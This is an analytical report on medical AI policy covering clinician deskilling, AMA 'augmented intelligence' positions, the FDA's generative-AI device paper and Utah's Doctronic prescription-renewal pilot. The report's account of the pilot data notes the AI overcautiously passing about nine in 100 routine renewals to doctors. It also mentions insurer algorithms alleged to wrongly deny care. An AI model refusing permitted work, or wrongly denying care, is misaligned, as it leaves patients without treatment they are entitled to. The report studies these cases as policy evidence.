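Deskilling connects the job-displacement and patient-safety frames. A doctor who loses skill becomes easier to replace. That doctor is also less able to catch a polyp that the software misses, or to work when the hospital has no software, for example after the cyberattacks that the computer scientist Catherine Menon mentioned to the Science Media Centre. Lenharo cites a 2026 survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

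Endoscopists have less reason than radiologists to use the argument about lost skill to protect their jobs. Somebody still has to steer the camera and remove the polyps, and the model predicts that AI would create more colonoscopies. But the argument does help preserve their authority, because it implies that hospitals must maintain unaided human skill.

Deskilling also differs from most safety problems because it may get worse as software becomes more accurate. Doctors have little reason to rely on a program that is often wrong, but more reason to rely on one that is usually right. Testing the software before sale, or on a hospital's own patients, would therefore not reveal the problem unless someone also tested the doctors.

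### Should hospitals rely less on human review?

Deskilling can also support the case for AI that works without a doctor. If doctors who use AI get worse at checking it, their review protects patients less, and it might be safer to develop software that can work alone than to rely on that review. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, told the Science Media Centre that some people would ask "who cares if more cancer is identified", while others would reply that unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

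The figures in the Polish study don't support Tucker's reading that AI still finds more cancers overall. Budzyń and colleagues mainly measured adenomas, and the doctors found them less often with AI than they had before it was introduced.

A less skilled reviewer can also still be useful. In Langlotz's lung-nodule example, the radiologist and the AI make unrelated mistakes, and the radiologist catches 90% of the nodules that the AI misses. If the radiologist's skill fell to 70%, they would still catch 70% of those nodules. Review stops helping if the radiologist mostly repeats the AI's mistakes, or is wrong more often than right when overruling it.

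The case for relying less on people is therefore stronger for reading mammograms, where software can produce a result by itself, than for colonoscopy. Even for mammograms, the case requires evidence that the software does at least as well alone as with a reviewer. A fall in the reviewer's skill is a good reason to measure how much the reviewer adds, but it isn't evidence that the software does as well alone.

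Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the Polish study's title, reject both alarm and a retreat from AI. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning for polyps and more on exposing the whole lining. They compare this to relying on calculators and autopilot, and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is missing or wrong. Such a shift is plausible, but the Polish researchers did not measure whether doctors got better at anything else.

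### Advice without obligation

The most detailed professional response is ESGE's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, published in December 2025. It says that doctors should be competent in standard endoscopy before using AI, learn about automation bias and train not to rely exclusively on the software. It also says that hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI, and may consider withdrawing it if results get worse. Mori and colleagues found too little evidence to say when trainees should start using AI. ESGE states in a disclaimer that its position statements "are not rules".

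Practice without AI has even less official backing. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled "AI-off" periods, in routine work or on simulators, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without AI. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, who helped write the curriculum, call for similar sessions for trainees. If AI does help doctors find dangerous growths, those who practise without it on real patients may miss some, which is a good reason to use simulators where they are realistic enough.

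Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that some hospitals are voluntarily adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment. The American College of Physicians' 2026 ethics paper and an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* also cite deskilling, but neither is legally binding. Van de Sande and colleagues point to the AI literacy duties in the European Union's AI Act, but a doctor can understand how a program works and still be unable to do the work without it.

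Fear of legal blame could work against all this advice. As Tucker noted, a doctor who overrules AI and turns out to be wrong may have to defend the decision, so agreeing with it can seem less risky. In its 2025 consensus statement, *The legal and ethical framework for AI in gastrointestinal endoscopy*, the World Endoscopy Organization asks professional societies to define clear liability guidelines for AI-supported diagnosis.

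These safeguards predate the publication of the Polish study. ESGE's panel voted on its curriculum in February 2025, six months before the study appeared, and the society had warned about deskilling in 2019. The study could still have had some influence, because Mori led the curriculum and also worked on the study, whose data collection ended in 2022.

Endoscopists wrote the curriculum, so the profession clearly influenced its advice. The wording is weaker evidence that fear of deskilling prompted that advice, since doctors used the adenoma detection rate to measure quality long before AI, and monitoring it would be a sensible precaution with any new tool. But the suggestion of a "washout period" after a hospital has introduced AI, to observe its effect on doctors' own ability, does point to concern about deskilling.

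The argument has had less effect outside the profession. NICE's committee discussed deskilling in a draft assessment of polyp-detection software. It considered a large British study that measured detection before AI was introduced and after it was withdrawn, but concluded that changes in the mix of patients could also explain any difference. It declined to draw strong conclusions from studies not designed to test for deskilling.

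## The American Medical Association and "augmented intelligence"

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American physicians, writes AI policy for the whole of medicine and has called the technology "augmented intelligence" since 2018. In November 2024 it adopted the position that whoever oversees medical AI should be a physician who could do the same work without it. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA*, which the AMA publishes, that this kind of oversight may soon make care worse. Emanuel had warned radiologists about machine learning a decade earlier. Other medical societies use the AMA's vocabulary, but its influence on federal rules is harder to find.

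### From broad aims to detailed rules

The AMA's House of Delegates sets its policy at meetings each June and November. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution written for the June 2026 meeting, reprints the AMA's three main policies on AI, H-480.940, H-480.939 and H-480.931.

AMA policy H-480.940, from June 2018, mostly lists the association's intentions to bring practising physicians into the design of AI, promote transparent and clinically validated products, and look into liability. In the AMA's announcement, board member Jesse Ehrenfeld made a testable prediction that combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician" could give care that "outperforms what either can do alone".

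A year later the delegates adopted policy H-480.939, which sets conditions for paying for AI and specifies who should be liable when it fails. The AMA's announcement quotes Gerald Harmon, a former chair of its board, who wanted to make sure that technology did not "get ahead of our humanity and creativity as physicians".

The AMA issued principles on AI in 2023, and in June 2024 its trustees gave delegates a long report on disclosure, liability, privacy and cybersecurity. Two resolutions accompanied the report. One would have made "augmented intelligence" the AMA's preferred term, and the other concerned insurers' use of AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. According to MDedge's *AMA Wrestles With AI But Acts on Prior Authorization, Other Concerns*, delegates largely applauded the aims but could not agree, and postponed the decision until November.

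Some asked what counts as AI and whether every tool needs guardrails. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician, doubted that doctors could tell patients about their use of AI, since few doctors know where the algorithms are in their own record systems. He suggested demanding transparency from the companies instead. Steven Kroft, who edits a pathology journal, complained that the report ignored fake research papers written with language models.

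The policy that delegates adopted in November, H-480.931, addresses both complaints. It places extensive disclosure duties on developers, though the trustees may have planned that before Libby spoke. It also calls for journals to require authors to disclose their use of AI and check any references it generates. That only partly solves Kroft's problem, because people who fabricate papers will not disclose how they did it. In the report behind the policy, the AMA acknowledges the June comments and says its staff also consulted several specialty societies and outside experts.

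### What the word commits the AMA to

The AMA says it uses "augmented" to emphasise that the technology should enhance human intelligence rather than replace it. Whether a program counts as augmented intelligence therefore depends on how people use it. Software that marks spots on a mammogram for a radiologist qualifies, but the same software would not if it sent out the report by itself.

If "AI" means tools that assist physicians, then "AI cannot replace physicians" is true by definition, however well the software performs. The last clause of the 2019 policy states that AI "is designed to enhance human intelligence". This wrongly describes autonomous products such as the eye test IDx-DR, but it makes more sense as a statement of what the AMA wants.

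The term "augmented" still leaves room for autonomous AI. The 2019 policy has a clause on liability for "autonomous AI systems with clinical applications", and the AMA maintains the billing code that covers the eye test. The 2024 policy says that "with few exceptions" there "generally should be" a qualified human in the loop. So the AMA's default is that a physician decides, and anyone who wants an exception has to argue for it.

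In June 2026, delegates tightened this by telling the AMA to seek laws requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous tools to work with the physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician" (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). This requirement would leave the tools very little autonomy if read strictly, but on a looser reading a family doctor would meet it by ordering the eye test.

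### Who gains from each clause

Most of the clauses give something to patients and something to physicians, in very different proportions.

| Clause | What patients gain | What physicians gain |
|---|---|---|
| Payment only for clinically validated AI (2019) | Protection from untested products | Better tools |
| Payment only for AI that fits decision-making "familiar to physicians" (2019) | Advice a doctor can check | A say in how software may reach its answers |
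| Developers of autonomous AI accept liability (2019) | An insured company to claim against | Protection from lawsuits |
| No payment for AI sold with gag clauses (2019) | Earlier warning of defects | The same warning |
| No penalty for physicians who decline to use AI (2019) | Protection if the tool is poor | Freedom to refuse even a good tool |
| Developers disclose data, testing and limits (2024) | Better-informed choice of products | Facts they could not get alone |
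| The person in the loop is a physician (2024) | A skilled check | Control over a task that other professions might share |

The FDA clears most AI devices because they are equivalent to something already on sale. Insurers could demand more by refusing to pay for devices without clinical validation and "high-quality clinical evidence". Mammography CAD shows why this might be worth doing, since practices received extra payment for it whether or not the software helped.

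The requirement that AI fit decision-making familiar to physicians is harder to defend. Suppose a program predicted heart attacks accurately from a pattern in heart tracings that no cardiologist uses. It could pass every clinical trial and still fail this requirement. Familiar reasoning is useful because doctors can check it, but good trials are stronger evidence that a program works than its similarity to what doctors already do.

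The AMA holds that liability should generally fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent harm. For autonomous AI, it says this is the developer, who should carry medical liability insurance. It also says a hospital or insurer should be liable if it forces doctors to use a system and this prevents them from avoiding harm. The AMA's clause against gag clauses, which are agreements not to discuss flaws or injuries, clearly serves patients, because a hospital bound by such an agreement cannot warn other hospitals about a malfunction.

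The 2024 policy added that physicians should not be liable for a technology's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about it. This is fair to a doctor whom a vendor misled, but it might leave some patients with nobody to claim against. If a patient is harmed because a doctor reasonably followed bad advice from an assistive program, the 2024 policy protects the doctor, and the developer's duty to accept liability under the 2019 policy covers only autonomous systems.

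A clause on misinformation in the 2024 policy seems to close this gap. It says that developers of "AI systems" must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, and it does not mention autonomy. The clause cites the 2019 policy as its basis, though the 2019 clause is narrower. The AMA has since issued a framework for clinical AI liability that calls for "clear accountability".

The 2024 policy lists eleven kinds of information that developers should provide before a sale. They include regulatory status, intended patients and setting, known limitations, and the developers' conflicts of interest. Developers should state where the training data came from, how complete they are, what period they cover, how diverse the patients were and how accurate the labels are. They should also show how the product performed at similar institutions and explain how they will monitor it for deterioration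 after the sale.

The facts on the AMA's list would have helped a hospital that was considering Epic's first sepsis alarm. The CONSORT-AI checklist covers some of the same facts, but hospitals buy many products that have never been in a published trial. The AMA's list has little force, though, because if a developer refuses to provide the facts, the policy is only that buyers should "carefully consider" whether to go ahead.

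The same policy also states that voluntary compliance "is not sufficient" and that medical AI needs national rules, a tougher position than the Joint Commission's voluntary guidance of 2025.

### The "qualified human"

Under the 2024 policy, a qualified human must be a licensed physician and must also have the training to provide the same service independently, "without the aid of AI".

Requiring physicians to be competent without AI protects patients, because someone who cannot read a scan alone will struggle to notice that software has misread it. The requirement also makes deskilling a concern for the AMA, since a physician who came to rely on AI could stop being qualified without anyone noticing. The AMA does not say how hospitals should test for this.

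Requiring a physician mainly protects physicians. An optometrist may be better than a family doctor at checking a program that grades retinal photographs, and a pharmacist may be better at checking one that looks for drug interactions. The requirement would also exclude a psychologist supervising a therapy chatbot. Requiring "a licensed clinician able to provide the service without AI" would give patients nearly the same protection. The AMA uses similar wording elsewhere in the policy, where it says that patients should be able to ask for further review by a "licensed clinician".

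The definition is also hard to apply to software that does something new. IDx-DR is used in primary care because the doctors there cannot read retinal photographs, so none of them is a qualified human for that test. If a program could detect a disease from an image in which no physician can see it, nobody would qualify. The policy's "few exceptions" would have to cover such products, which may become more common as AI improves.

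In its position on the federal government's AI plan, the AMA also calls clinical experts "uniquely qualified" to decide whether a tool is valid for a given use. They are well placed to judge whether it suits their patients and daily work. But the Michigan researchers found the sepsis alarm's faults by comparing its scores with what happened to thousands of patients, which requires statistical skill as much as clinical experience.

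### The same word in other medical bodies

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which has 163,000 members, published an ethics paper on AI on 31 August 2026. Like the AMA, the ACP treats AI as "augmented" intelligence and not as a substitute for a physician's judgment, a position it also took in 2024, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). In its announcement, the ACP (2026) says that AI should support the relationship between patient and physician, preserve physicians' judgment and promote equitable care.

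The ACP's paper is about how a conscientious doctor should behave, including on privacy, disclosure and fairness, while much of the AMA's policy makes demands on developers, insurers and governments. The ACP's concern about deskilling also puts an obligation on doctors, unlike most of the AMA's clauses on payment and liability.

On 1 October the two joined four other societies in a statement on "the role of augmented intelligence in healthcare". The other signatories listed by the American College of Physicians represent family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, and surgeons. The list does not include the national societies for radiology and pathology, the specialties that forecasters in 2016 expected AI to displace first. The World Medical Association, a federation of national associations, uses both terms, calling its policy a statement on "artificial and augmented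 intelligence".

Agreement among these bodies is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they share members and physicians in all of them have a similar interest in staying in charge. Physicians also have direct experience of the technology. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reports that 81% of physicians in a 2026 AMA survey said they used AI in their work, about double the share in 2023. Nearly all of that use is assistive, so they have learned more about AI as a helper than about AI working alone.

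### The case against a doctor in the loop

Emanuel wrote the *JAMA* essay of August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow, Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai Health. Khosla Ventures has published the text on its website. The four argue that generative AI already matches or beats licensed physicians at five tasks:

- getting the relevant information from a patient
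- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic disease

They expect AI that can do such work alone to be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of care by 2030. They also expect the gap to grow, because AI is improving while doctors are at risk of losing skills. People would still perform physical procedures.

Their most important claim, quoted in Medical Economics, is that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. They base this on data "from medicine and other fields". They conclude that hybrid care, in which a person is present to correct the AI, is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". This directly contradicts what Ehrenfeld said in 2018.

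A doctor's review can introduce more errors than it corrects when a program is already very accurate. Suppose a program is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewing doctor corrects half of its 50 mistakes but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. Review then corrects 25 errors and introduces 19, so it helps slightly. If the program improves until it is right in 990 cases, and the doctor corrects and overrules it at the same rates, review corrects 5 errors and introduces about 20, so it now does harm.

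To show that review by doctors makes results worse, the essay needs evidence that doctors overrule correct AI answers more often than they fix wrong ones, and how often they do so will differ between tasks. Evidence of automation bias is not enough, because a doctor who always defers to the software adds cost without changing the results. Radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when AI misleads them, but the AI alone would have been wrong in all of those cases. Deskilling would make it more likely that review worsens results, though the evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is mixed.

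Human review could still be worthwhile when it lowers average accuracy, because some mistakes are worse than others. A doctor who orders 20 unnecessary blood tests but catches 5 missed heart attacks has helped patients. There may also be better ways to combine people and software than having a doctor check everything, such as letting AI decide which cases need a second reader, as in the Swedish mammography trial. That trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show which arrangement is best.

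In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, the physician Sumant Ranji calls the essay's prediction bold and thinks medicine's long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution. He uses a standard scheme that judges care by its structure, processes and outcomes, and all five of the essay's tasks are processes. Choosing the right test usually helps a patient, but the patient still has to get the test, and someone has to act on the result. To show that AI alone gives better care, researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes.

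Two of the four co-authors also stand to profit if they are right, as their job titles show (Advisory Board, 2026), while the AMA's members stand to lose. Neither interest settles the question. Researchers could answer it for each task by randomly assigning cases to a doctor, an AI, or both.

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied without evidence of that kind, asking Owens whether people with chest pain would really want a large language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". Chest pain supports his point because it may need an examination and urgent hands-on treatment, but Emanuel and colleagues had left physical procedures to clinicians. Calling medicine an art shifts the argument away from test scores, as Abbott's account of professions would predict. Whyte could have made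 a stronger reply by asking for validation in real patients, which the AMA has demanded in its own policy since 2019.

The essay is more persuasive on what would have to change. As epocrates summarises it, payers have no category for care delivered without a clinician, and liability rules assume that a person is supervising. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept a wider role for AI delays discussion of how to use and pay for it. But the AMA has discussed part of this for years, and its 2019 clause on insured developers is one of the few worked-out answers to the liability question.

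### The FDA's idea of testing software like a doctor

The day after the essay appeared, the FDA published its discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency had not yet authorised any such device, according to MedTech Dive, although it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with other kinds of AI.

The usual way to test medical software is to run it on a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA's worry that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". A chatbot that discusses symptoms can receive any sentence and give many different replies to it, so no sample can cover every possible exchange.

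The FDA therefore suggested assessing competence, roughly as boards assess doctors. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. Benchmark tests of medical knowledge, analysis, communication and safe behaviour would come first, followed by clinical confirmation. For a low-risk product, confirmation might mean running the software on past patients' records, or "shadow deployment", in which it runs in a working clinic but nobody acts on its answers. Riskier products might need a prospective study.

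The evidence a product needs would depend on its risk, which the FDA would judge on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving information to acting on its own. The other measures how much harm a wrong answer could do. Software that estimates a person's future risk of heart disease ranks low on independence, while software that tells a patient to go to an emergency department ranks higher. The FDA also asked whether software is riskier when used by patients, or by generalists rather than specialists, because these users may be less able to spot a wrong answer.

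The FDA's most contentious question is whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring is needed anyway, because many products will depend on a general-purpose model that another company can change at any time. But patients would bear some of the risk that trials now remove, and hospitals have a poor record of monitoring the AI they already use. The FDA stresses on its page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is for discussion only and proposes no change of policy.

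In its response, the AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which is close to what the FDA had proposed. Other provider groups were blunter, asking the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because their makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

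This argument is in tension with the AMA's claim that clinical experts are uniquely qualified to judge AI. The two views can be compatible if companies test whether the software works and clinicians decide whether it suits their patients. But organised medicine as a whole is then asking for much of the authority over AI with little of the liability.

The competency idea is also awkward for the AMA because, if the FDA examines software much as boards examine doctors, passing looks like a reason to let the software do a doctor's work. The AMA had already rejected that conclusion for licensing by November, according to its *Who can be licensed as a physician*.

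### Insurers' software

American insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Some use software to help decide. Physicians usually side with patients in disputes over these decisions, because a denial can deprive the patient of care, reduce the doctor's income, and take up hours of the doctor's time in appeals.

Under the 2024 policy, when an automated system recommends limiting or denying care, the case should go automatically to a physician. That physician must be licensed in the patient's state and belong to the specialty that normally treats the condition. The treating doctor should be able to discuss the case before the insurer decides. Insurers should also audit their systems and publish their approval, denial and appeal rates.

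The AMA asks for this review only when the software recommends a limit or a denial. That makes sense, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave somebody untreated. A physician employed by the insurer may still agree with the software out of habit. Publishing denial rates alongside the review would help reveal this.

In June 2026 delegates asked for more, and Henry reports that the AMA will seek laws requiring insurers to show doctors and patients the clinical logic, sources and version history of any tool behind a denial. Insurers would also have to audit each tool at least once a year, and again after any material change to the model or to clinical guidelines. Asking for version history is sensible, but the AMA's own list of what developers should disclose about clinical tools does not include it.

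California already has a law of this kind. The Physicians Make Decisions Act, which the state's medical association sponsored, took effect in January 2025. It bars insurers from letting software deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may make that decision. Unlike the AMA's policy, the law does not require a physician, but it still protects patients by requiring clinical skill.

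### How far the AMA's policies reached

Other medical bodies have clearly adopted the distinctive word "augmented", which the AMA was using by 2018. It now appears in the titles or texts of their statements, one of which the AMA helped to issue. But the FDA's discussion paper is about "generative AI-enabled" devices, and "augmented" has had no visible effect on how the agency categorizes them.

The FDA's paper overlaps in substance with AMA policy. In 2019 the AMA asked regulators to consider the risk of harm and the "level of automation", which resemble the FDA's two scales. The AMA's definition of a qualified human and the FDA's question about generalists both depend on whether the user could catch a mistake. The AMA's policies came first, so they could have influenced the FDA, but there are better explanations for the overlap. The FDA has regulated devices according to risk for decades,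 and Arnold & Porter trace the question about users to the 2016 law that exempts software whose reasoning a professional can review. For the competency assessment, the FDA cited two recent studies that proposed regulating AI on the model of medical training.

The insurance law is stronger evidence that doctors had an effect, because a medical association sponsored it, but weaker evidence that the AMA's national policy did. California's governor signed the law in September 2024, two months before the AMA adopted its detailed clauses on insurers, so those clauses cannot have been the model. An earlier AMA policy on AI in prior authorization may have helped. Legislators had another reason to act, because patients had sued several large insurers in 2023, alleging that the insurers' algorithms had wrongly cut off care.

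The AMA has the most direct power over payment, through its billing codes. The code for automated retinal analysis came after the 2019 policy, and IDx-DR met that policy's main conditions on validation and liability. But a product with that record might well have received a code without the policy. Stronger evidence that the policy mattered would be a case where the AMA refused a code to a popular AI product because nobody had validated it in patients.

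## Utah's prescription-renewal trial and the dispute over licensing AI

The AMA wants a physician to direct any AI that acts on its own, but Utah is testing whether some AI can work without one. In January 2026 the state announced that a chatbot from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions. A doctor would approve each renewal at first, and later the chatbot would send renewals to pharmacies by itself. In April the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the trial. The officials refused, but two weeks later they proposed dropping a heart drug and adding checks on several others that had worried board members. By October Utah had approved three more health pilots, including one in which AI writes first prescriptions, and legislators in other states had introduced bills to license AI.

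### What Utah waived

State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular state rules while a company tests an AI product. The agency that regulates the field must agree to the suspension, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which the medical board advises.

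Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract the three parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. The division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

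To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that were due. If the answers fit its guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts or the patient may have a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The software is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

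The original list had 192 drugs, including birth control, vitamins, and treatments for high blood pressure, depression, and asthma. It also had some riskier ones, such as apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
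| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The first figure in the contract is a number of patients, though some accounts give it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the contract requires.

A doctor was therefore approving every renewal while much of the coverage described a machine working alone. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described Utah as letting AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor". The state had encouraged this impression in January, when *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce) referred to "autonomous AI", although it also quoted a senator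 who said that the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". The coverage was wrong about phase one, but the trial was supposed to lead to AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor approving each one.

### The board's letter and the state's reply

Eight physicians and three physician assistants, 11 of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members, signed the letter of 20 April. They argued on clinical grounds that every refill needs a fresh decision, because a patient may have developed a side effect or started a drug that interacts with the old one. Without reassessment, they wrote, people can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

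Officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They pointed out that the AI asks about these very things, that a doctor checks every renewal in phase one, and that patients must still see a doctor at regular intervals. The doctor's check was their main reason for refusing to suspend the trial. It is a good answer for phase one, but the board was objecting to a system that would eventually work without that check.

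The state conceded more in its memorandum of 6 May, in which officials at the Utah Department of Commerce accepted that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats, and that a text chat does not replace an examination. But they also said that refill requests now often go into a queue, where a covering clinician approves them after little individual review. A Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval.

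The board's standard for the AI was a careful doctor who does everything a refill should involve, while the state's was the hurried doctor patients often get. The state's standard is reasonable for patients who would otherwise get the hurried doctor or run out of medicine, but it is hard to apply because, as the memorandum acknowledges, there is little precise national data on how closely doctors review refills.

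The state's case for the trial also depends on how many people go without medicine because they cannot get a renewal. The memorandum cites estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients do not take their medicines as prescribed. The second figure greatly overstates what Doctronic could prevent. Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes people who cannot afford the drug.

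The board had the stronger case on consultation. It learned of the trial only after the launch, which officials did not deny. They replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan beforehand and suggested many changes, and that the office's director, Zach Boyd, had explained it at the board's March meeting. By then the trial had been running for at least two months. The contract provided for sharing results with the board but gave it no say before the launch. Alan Smith, the board's chair, speaking for himself, said members were essentially told "no, you don't have a say in it", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Officials, in turn, objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

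The board also wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden its duty to protect patients. Officials replied that the state had no interest in any company's profits. That may be true, but Doctronic has a financial interest, since it sells $39 video visits and wants its AI to take over much more routine care. Doctors have a financial interest too. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), summarising an article by the health law professor Michelle Mello, notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in. Doctors can catch other health problems at these visits, and they are also paid for them.

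The last disagreement was over who may judge whether the AI is safe. The board wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal, and the state said such people already had. The two sides differed on whether these reviewers should be the board's members or experts chosen by the office. ABC News reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. Officials reminded the board that its role was advisory, but invited it to examine the trial's data and comment on future proposals. Although the trial was meant to test whether the programme met the standard of care safely, they also wrote that it was "already operating safely at the standard of care".

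The board overstated its position when it wrote that refills require "physician authorization". Three of its signers were physician assistants, and Utah also lets nurse practitioners and some other professionals prescribe. As with the AMA's definition of a "qualified human", the board's argument supports review by a skilled clinician better than it supports review by a physician.

### The internists' conditions

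On 25 June the American College of Physicians wrote to the board and copied the governor. It acknowledged that doctors were reviewing renewals but objected to the plan to end advance review. Before that change, it wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies in varied groups of patients to check whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly refuses renewals or serves some groups worse than others. The college also asked for reporting of near misses and clear rules on who is responsible for harm.

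The college urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" such evidence exists. This position leaves more room for AI than the Illinois therapy law, whose restrictions apply regardless of evidence. But the college also said that "appropriate physician oversight" must accompany autonomous use, and it did not say whether a doctor must approve each renewal in advance or could check a sample. Requiring advance approval would rule out autonomy altogether, while phase three might meet the condition if checking a sample is enough. Like the radiology societies in 2020, the college named no acceptable error rate.

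### What the early data can show

In May the state published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommended renewal in 72 cases. The reviewing doctor agreed in about 66 of them and wanted more information, such as a blood test, in the other six.
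- It passed 28 cases to a doctor. The doctor thought it was right to do so in about 19 and overcautious in nine.

A second doctor reviewed the recommended renewals that the first had questioned. For 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one doctor found renewal appropriate. An unsupervised system would therefore have sent the pharmacy about two renewals in every 100 requests that neither doctor approved.

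The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because second doctors reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so their opinions could only raise the score. They might have questioned some of the cases the first doctor approved if they had reviewed those too. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. To establish that, two doctors would have to review the same random sample independently.

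The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. The reviewers judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about. Automation bias, which the American College of Physicians mentioned in its letter, could have made them more likely to agree with the AI.

Doctronic's contract lists what the company must measure but sets no minimum score, so there is no agreed standard for judging whether 91% or 97% is good enough. Utah did set minimums in a second pilot, with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with Legion's AI more than 98% of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's published results would not meet the first target,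 even using the 97% figure.

Most of the disagreements may not have been dangerous. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in an update titled *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disagreements as none, minor or minor to moderate. This is mildly reassuring, but the company did the rating itself, and the office knew only of incidents that Doctronic or the public had reported.

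Even a perfect record in phase one would leave considerable doubt. Suppose doctors reviewed one renewal for each of the 250 patients and found no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1.2%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.988 multiplied by itself 250 times). The trial could therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.2%. The shortcut is to divide three by the number of cases:

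3 ÷ 250 = 0.012

A rate of 1.2% would mean 12,000 serious errors in every million renewals. If phase two also had no serious errors, the limit would fall to 0.24% over 1,250 cases. Both limits hold only if the reviewers notice every serious error and later patients resemble the first ones.

Changes to the software would weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it had been overcautious. That would help patients whom the AI had needlessly sent to a doctor, but it could also let through more renewals that a doctor should have seen, and results from the cautious version would not show how often this happened. State officials wrote that they were not rushing to make the system less cautious.

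Outside security testers tried to misuse the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office replied that its safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that the system cannot dispense controlled substances. This reply does not fully address the risk that people will lie to get other drugs, though they can also lie to telehealth doctors.

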